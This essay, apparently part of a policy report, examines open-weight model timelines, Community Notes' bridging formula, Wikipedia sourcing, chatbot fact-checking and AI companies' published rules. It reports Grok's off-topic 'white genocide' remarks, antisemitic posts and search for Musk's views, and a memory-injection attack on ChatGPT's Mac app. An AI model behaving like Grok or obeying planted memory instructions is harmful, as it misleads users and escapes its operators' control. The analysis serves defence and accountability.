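Keeping the best models closed delays misuse by a few months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimates the delay by finding the first public closed model that scored at least as high as a given open model on a general index of ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its level 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

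The more relevant figure for misuse is the 64 days between Fable 5.1's release and the publication of Kimi's weights, because someone who wanted this level of ability without any controls had to wait that long. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same level earlier with private models, so a developer that warns defenders before a release can give them more time.

The delay seems to be longer for hacking. In July 2026, AISI put it at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. In October, Barry reached a similar figure for the research group Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Companies can repair a lot of software in half a year if they use the closed models to look for flaws, but users also have to receive the repairs in time. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an experiment in which an open model turned published Firefox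 fixes into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before the updates had reached users.

Developers of open models could leave more time for testing before release. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own service for 12 days before it released the weights, and AISI published its test results more than a month after that, when nobody could withdraw the model. If Moonshot had waited for a test like AISI's, it could still have decided not to release the weights.

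A delay of a few months does almost nothing to prevent political manipulation. A propagandist who wants fifty versions of a false news story doesn't need the newest model, because older open ones write well enough and will stay available. Closing future models would do little to stop them, but would make it harder for researchers to find out what those models have learned to leave out.

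## Can published rules and public participation replace central filtering?

Published rules and public participation can replace some central filtering of political claims. They leave the disputed material in place and add a correction or an explanation, so a mistake does less damage than a wrongful block. But most corrections that volunteers propose never reach the public, and many of the rest arrive after most people have seen the falsehood.

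### How Community Notes picks a note

Community Notes is X's system for attaching short corrections to misleading posts. Volunteers write the notes, and other volunteers rate them as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X began testing the system in 2021 under the name Birdwatch, and Meta, TikTok and Google have since built similar systems.

A simple vote would let the larger political side choose the notes. X uses bridging instead, which means ranking content by the approval it gets from people who usually disagree. *Birdwatch* (2022), which describes the original method, predicts each rating from four parts:

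predicted rating = general average + rater's term + note's term + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The rater's term is higher for people who call most notes helpful. The note's term measures how helpful people find the note after adjusting for their viewpoints. The software estimates viewpoint scores by finding the values that best reproduce all the ratings. *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) explains that it does this without labels for who is liberal or conservative. X shows a note only if the note's term reaches 0.40 and the note passes further checks.

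Suppose a post claims that a city spent $10 million on a statue. Note A reads, "The mayor's critics are always lying." Note B links to the city's accounts, which list the cost as $1 million. Left-wing raters find both notes helpful, and right-wing raters find only Note B helpful. A rating of "helpful" counts as 1 and "not helpful" as 0. Suppose also that the general average is 0.3, all raters are equally generous, and left-wing raters have a viewpoint of −1 and right-wing raters +1. Note A then gets a viewpoint of −0.5 and Note B gets 0.

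| | Note A, left-wing rater | Note A, right-wing rater | Note B, either rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| General average | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Rater's term | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Note's term | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Predicted rating | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

Note B passes the threshold and Note A fails. Even if another hundred left-wing raters called Note A helpful, making nearly all its ratings positive, Note A's own term would stay at 0.2 because the viewpoint scores already account for their approval.

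If only left-wing people had rated Note A, either its own term or its viewpoint score could explain the ratings. X's software would attribute them more to the viewpoint score, because it penalises a large note term five times as heavily as a large viewpoint score. The note's term would be about 0.12.

That penalty also holds back notes with few ratings, which the table doesn't show. Laprevotte (2026) calculates in *Needs More Ratings* that every note in effect starts with about nine ratings of zero helpfulness. Note B's term after *k* ratings would therefore be roughly 0.7 × *k*/(*k* + 9). Four unanimous ratings would give it only 0.22, and it would need 12 to reach 0.40. This stops a few friends from getting a note published on their own, but it also delays good notes.

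### Accurate, late and rare

The notes that X displays are mostly accurate, at least on COVID-19 vaccines, the subject researchers have checked most carefully. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found 97% of the vaccine notes it examined entirely accurate. Miller, Baxter and colleagues work on Community Notes, but other researchers conducted the study.

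*Beyond the Crowd* (2025) is less reassuring about health notes in general. Its AI-based checker's results conflicted with people's "helpful" ratings in 11.7% of cases on relevance and 14.0% on correctness. Some notes cited sources that didn't support them. The checker makes mistakes, so these aren't exact error rates, but two human experts reviewed 89 of the notes it had marked incorrect and found recurring faults. Bridging measures whether people with different views approve of a note, so a false note can pass if both sides share a misconception.

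Speed is a bigger problem. According to Laprevotte, notes appear on average 26 hours after the post. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites research which found that a note attached within 12 hours cuts reposts by about 50%, but one attached after 48 hours cuts them by less than 10%. Most notes therefore do little to hinder propaganda that only needs to spread for a day.

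Most notes never appear. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) counted 1.85 million notes in X's data up to January 2025. X was showing 7.9% of them, raters had rejected 4.0%, and the other 88.1% were still waiting for more ratings or more agreement. Meta has reported that it publishes about 6% of its notes.

Many of the notes that are never shown are bad or unnecessary, so a low display rate isn't a failure in itself. But the Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* cites a study of misleading posts that had an accurate proposed note. In 74% of cases, users never saw that note. Laprevotte found that, among waiting notes that had passed every main check except the 0.40 threshold, about a third had good enough ratings but too few of them. Among the older notes in that group, 44% received no further ratings after their first day.

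*Fact-check?* (2026) gives another measure of coverage, using posts that people had asked Grok to check. Its figures, multiplied together, imply that X displayed notes flagging about 7% of the posts that Grok judged false and about 1.6% of those it judged true. Grok's verdicts can be wrong, and some notes on true posts only added context, but the notes still missed most of the false posts and flagged few true ones.

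*Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) found that 30.2% of displayed notes later lost their helpful status and disappeared. Once a note appears, many more people rate it, and they tend to approve or object depending on whether they usually agree with its author. Notes about politics and health, and notes on posts by influential users, were more likely to disappear. Some of them probably deserved to, but the pattern suggests that notes are least stable on the subjects propagandists care about most.

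Crises are the hardest test for public participation. The Oversight Board describes research on five high-profile accounts that spread false information during the 2024 riots after the Southport stabbings in England. The accounts published 1,060 posts at the height of the riots, and only one received a note.

### Faking agreement

Bridging protects against a crowd from one side, so an attacker has to imitate raters from both sides. Selvam and colleagues at Stanford and X showed in simulations that coordinated accounts could build rating histories that made them look like people with opposing views, then all approve the same note. Up to 10.7% of notes with below-median scores could have crossed the threshold with fewer than ten such ratings.

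The figure covers only the core formula. X also looks for accounts with suspiciously similar ratings and requires approval from both sides. After the research, X added a check that recalculates a note's score using only ratings it requested from contributors. If that score differs too much from the original, X withholds the note. An attacker can't choose which accounts X will ask, so they need far more accounts, about a hundred times as many if X asked 1% of them.

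Attackers can also try to hide accurate notes. The Oversight Board quotes a finding that 5–20% of raters could suppress helpful notes they targeted. Hiding an accurate note may be easier than publishing a false one, because an accurate note needs agreement and an attacker only has to prevent it.

Rules against bad raters can discourage honest dissent. In September 2022, X began restricting note writing to people whose ratings had tended to match the final outcomes. Alimohammadi and colleagues found that raters in the minority then moved towards the majority, and that controversial topics received relatively fewer notes. They suspect that people rated strategically to keep their privileges. This is plausible, but the rule may not explain the whole shift, because X changed owners and opened the programme to the wider public in the same months.

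The formula also assumes that one line can describe how people disagree. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) notes that X still gives each rater a single viewpoint score. In the United States, this score mostly tracks the divide between left and right. In a country divided by religion, language and caste, two large groups that disagree about taxes may share a prejudice against a small third group. The formula would count their shared prejudice as agreement across a divide and could publish a harmful note about the third group. The Oversight Board therefore advises Meta to take extreme care in such countries, and to keep notes out of countries at war or with a history of large disinformation networks, where people also badly need corrections.

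### When AI writes the notes

Since September 2025, X has let approved AI systems propose notes, which human volunteers then rate. Miller and colleagues report that the number of helpful notes per day has risen by 86% since then. In June 2026, X's own AI writer produced 52% of the notes shown while using only 22% of volunteers' ratings, partly because it deletes drafts that are doing badly. Among posts with a helpful note, 42% had only AI-written notes and 30% had only human-written ones, so the AI writers seem to have added coverage rather than only replacing human writers.

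It is harder to tell whether AI notes are better. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, from the American think tank R Street, found that X showed 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human notes between September 2025 and March 2026. But AI writers choose from posts that users have already flagged, while people can write about any post. Li and Bakker's *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) compared notes on the same posts and found the reverse, with X showing 13% of their AI writer's notes and 18% of the human ones.

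Timing probably explains much of that result. Their AI writer had to wait until users flagged a post, so its notes usually came later and got fewer ratings. When Li and Bakker counted only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher, at 0.21 compared with 0.18. Raters across the political spectrum tended to prefer the AI notes, though the advantage was smallest on the right. None of these comparisons measures accuracy directly.

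AI also concentrates note writing in a few accounts. The news site Indicator found that eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. Human writing was already concentrated, with the top 1% of authors writing almost a third of the helpful notes in 2024, according to Indicator. But X's own AI writer uses Grok models, and the company that makes Grok also runs X. A slant in Grok could therefore affect which corrections volunteers can choose from, though they can still reject them. Outsiders can check the AI writer's instructions because its code is public, but they can learn less from the code about what the models learned in training.

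Meta does not plan to accept notes submitted by AI. The Oversight Board supports this caution and worries that AI writers with similar training will crowd out minority views. X could reduce the risk by limiting the share of notes from any one operator, though this would make the process somewhat slower.

### Wikipedia's public arguments about sources

Wikipedia has relied on volunteers for much longer. Anyone can edit most articles, the site keeps every earlier version, and any editor can undo a change. Statements that editors challenge need a reliable published source, and editors use public pages to argue about which sources are reliable.

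Editors restrict some subjects more tightly. On English Wikipedia, normally only people whose accounts are at least 30 days old and have at least 500 edits can edit articles about the war between Russia and Ukraine. A newcomer who thinks the article on Bucha is wrong can still propose a change on its discussion page. The rule limits participation, but it applies whichever side the newcomer supports, and anyone can still read the articles.

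English Wikipedia's treatment of RT contrasts with the EU's ban. After a public discussion in 2020, editors decided that RT was generally unreliable and should not normally support factual claims. An article can still cite RT for what RT itself said. The decision and the arguments for it remain public, and editors can reopen the question.

These defences matter for AI because chatbots often cite Wikipedia and developers train on it. DFRLab and CheckFirst counted almost 2,000 links to the Pravda network across Wikipedia's language editions. Editors can remove such links and add a site to a public blacklist, so that the software blocks any edit that links to it. But somebody has to notice the links first, and a small edition may have only a few active editors.

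A small Wikipedia edition can also fall under the control of one faction. For about a decade, nationalist administrators dominated Croatian Wikipedia and blocked editors who objected, until volunteers from the wider Wikipedia community helped remove the administrators. Public records made the problem easier to prove, but the people causing it held power on the site. Open participation therefore needs some outside authority that can step in.

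### Giving chatbots something to find

Fact-checkers can fill a data void by publishing an accurate article where a chatbot would otherwise find only the planted story. *Fact-Checks Can Help Inoculate LLMs Against Disinformation* tested four leading models on 63 fabrications from eight known influence operations, collecting 2,268 answers. It found that even one published fact-check could move a model from hedging about a fabrication to rejecting it. This defence removes no content, and it helps every chatbot that finds the article, as well as readers who don't use chatbots.

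A larger study shows how much a model's accuracy depends on getting the right article. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes tests of 15 models on more than 6,000 claims rated by the American fact-checking site PolitiFact. The models had to predict which of six ratings, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", PolitiFact had given each claim. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025), the paper on these tests, reports that the models were unreliable even when they could reason at length and search the web, but did well with a database of fact-checks.

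That test partly measures how well models look things up, because the database drew on PolitiFact's own articles. It shows that models can use a good fact-check but leaves open how they would judge a claim nobody has checked. Predicting one of six ratings is also harder than telling true from false, since two careful people could disagree about whether a claim is "half true" or "mostly true".

Published fact-checks don't always correct chatbots' answers. Full Fact found that several models went on repeating claims it had corrected. A chatbot may fail to find the article, or may find many copies of the false story alongside it. Fact-checkers could help by stating the claim and the verdict in the first lines, in the languages people are likely to ask in.

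The supply of fact-checks is also fragile. R Street found that AI-written notes often cited Reuters, the BBC, Snopes and other professional outlets, so notes depend partly on work that others pay for. Meta ended its American fact-checking programme when it announced its notes system. The Oversight Board cites media reports that Meta renewed its fact-checking contracts outside the United States for 2026, but with less money. A company that replaces fact-checkers with notes may therefore end up with worse notes.

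### Rules that anyone can read

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution, both public, give roughly the same guidance on contested questions. The model should describe the main views fairly, avoid pushing its own opinion, and say so plainly when the evidence supports one side. NPR quotes the Model Spec's instruction to emphasise positions "with the strongest scientific support."

That rule works well for vaccines and badly for abortion, where people disagree mainly about values. The difficult cases lie in between. Whether immigration lowers wages is a factual question, but economists disagree about it, so applying the rule requires judging how much they disagree. Publishing the rule doesn't settle such cases, but it lets critics show that an answer breaks the company's own standard, and it makes policy changes easier to notice.

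Companies have begun to test whether their models follow these rules. In November 2025, Anthropic published a test of 1,350 pairs of requests, such as one for an argument in favour of a policy and one for an argument against it. Gemini 2.5 Pro treated the two sides even-handedly in 97% of pairs, Grok 4 in 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 in 95%, GPT-5 in 89% and Llama 4 in 66%. An Anthropic model judged the answers, so the small differences among the top three models mean little. A month earlier, OpenAI had estimated from its own test that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers showed signs of political bias. That share is low partly because most conversations have nothing to do with politics.

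People's impressions were quite different. In a Stanford study from May 2025, more than 10,000 Americans judged answers by 24 models to 30 political questions. On most questions, both Republicans and Democrats thought that nearly all the leading models leaned left. This suggests that companies shouldn't be the only judges of their own neutrality, though it doesn't prove the answers were biased, because an accurate answer can seem slanted to someone who is wrong.

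A model can also be even-handed about one country's parties but not about the world's leaders. In the Oversight Board's 2026 test, models refused to criticise repressive governments more than twice as often as they refused to criticise permissive ones. Anthropic's pairs did not cover these requests. When developers publish their tests, as Anthropic did, others can more easily find such gaps and add the missing questions.

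### What publishing Grok's prompts did not prevent

On 14 May 2025, Grok began making unprompted remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, including in reply to a question about a baseball player's earnings. xAI said Grok had received an unauthorised instruction to give a particular response on a political topic. Besides publishing its prompts and tightening its reviews, the company promised to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

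Less than two months later, Grok posted antisemitic comments that praised Adolf Hitler, as Fortune (2025) reported. By then xAI was publishing its prompts, and anyone could read a recently added instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI removed that instruction and later blamed a change to other code, which was live for about 16 hours and brought back old instructions, including one to reflect the tone of the posts Grok was answering.

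Publishing the prompts therefore gave outsiders an early clue, but it didn't stop anyone from writing a bad instruction or make xAI test it properly. Someone reading the prompts on GitHub also can't be sure that Grok receives those instructions and no others.

Some behaviour doesn't come from the prompt. Also in July 2025, users noticed that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Elon Musk's posts before giving an opinion on Israel and the Palestinians. Simon Willison, the developer who had examined other companies' prompts, found no instruction in the prompt to do this. He guessed that the model knew Musk owned xAI and inferred that Musk's opinion mattered. The published prompt was still useful because it helped rule out the most obvious explanation.

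Publishing prompts is easy, but it would work better if an independent auditor could confirm that the published prompt matched the one in use and the company recorded who approved each change.

### Telling users why an answer is missing

The Oversight Board wants AI companies to disclose the government requests they receive about their models' output, whether these concern training or the finished product, and to explain how they responded. It also wants companies to publish a policy for demands that conflict with human rights law. When a restriction affects an answer, the Board wants users to get a notice naming the country and the law, company rule or government pressure involved. Google and some social media companies already publish reports on government requests to remove content.

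Companies can't rely on a model to write these notices, because the reasons it gives for refusing are often wrong. The notice should come from the part of the system that applied the restriction. This is easy when a filter blocks a request, because the software can record which rule it used. It is much harder when a model has learned in training to avoid a subject, since the company may not know the restriction exists. For this reason, Board member Suzor, writing about the same research in *An Export We Don't Want*, also asks for continuous assessment by independent experts.

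Some governments will forbid companies from revealing individual government requests. A company could still report how many it has received from each country, or say that it cannot guarantee complete answers about a subject in a particular country. Either would tell users more than a vague refusal.

A notice is most useful if the user can act on it. Meta let people appeal fact-checking labels on their posts, but the Oversight Board found that they cannot appeal community notes, though Meta was considering letting them request more ratings. The lack of an appeal is less serious because a note carries no penalty. Chatbot companies could offer appeals to publishers whose sites they exclude, since a publisher has more to lose than someone whose post receives a note and can usually show who owns the site.

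### Letting users choose

Users could choose which sources an AI prefers. Google's search engine has let people pick preferred news outlets since 2025, and a chatbot could offer similar settings. A researcher might turn on labelled Russian state media, while someone planning a holiday might leave it off. A wrong default would then do less harm, because users could change it.

The usual objection to letting users choose a chatbot's sources is that they will choose ones that confirm their views. Research on Community Notes supports this worry, since contributors tend to write notes on posts by their political opponents and to rate those opponents' notes as unhelpful. A chatbot that used only a user's favourite sources could make that user more confident but no better informed. A better setting would change which sources the chatbot tries first, while still letting it mention strong opposing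 evidence and say who runs a source. Users could still ignore that evidence, as they can now.

Attackers may also try to change the settings. A web page could once plant instructions in the stored memories of ChatGPT's Mac app, and attackers might try a similar method to add their own pages to a list of trusted sites. Only the user should be able to edit that list, and only outside the conversation.

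The public can also help write a model's rules. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. The organisers favoured statements that had support across different groups of voters, which is a form of bridging. The resulting rules had only about a 50% overlap with Anthropic's own. A model trained on them was about as capable as one trained on the company's rules, and showed less bias in a test of social stereotypes. In 2025, OpenAI ran a similar exercise with about 1,000 people from around the world and changed parts of its Model Spec.

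In both cases, the company chose whom to ask and what to do with the answers, so the public had only an advisory role. A thousand people are also too few to represent every minority a rule might affect. Still, a company that publishes people's proposals and its reasons for rejecting some of them is easier to hold to account than one that consults nobody.

### Does openness help attackers?

X's published code and ratings made the fake-agreement attack easier to plan. Selvam and colleagues estimate that an attacker could process every note's text for $20 or less, and they see no good way to raise this cost without giving up transparency. But they found the weakness using the same public data, and X fixed it before they published. X also releases its data with a 48-hour delay, which makes it harder to adjust an attack while a note is still new.

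How much a published rule helps an attacker depends on what the rule is about. If a developer announces that it gives less weight to sites with invented reporters, a propagandist can respond by using real names, which would be an improvement, or by hiding the invention better. If the developer publishes the exact score at which its software flags copied text, the propagandist can rewrite each article until it falls just below that score. Developers could reasonably publish the first kind of rule and share the second only with auditors.

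Notes and published rules can't replace filtering for the most dangerous material, such as weapon instructions. In *Community Notes PAO*, a 2026 statement on its plans for notes, Meta confirms that it will still remove misinformation likely to contribute directly to imminent physical harm or interfere with political processes such as elections.
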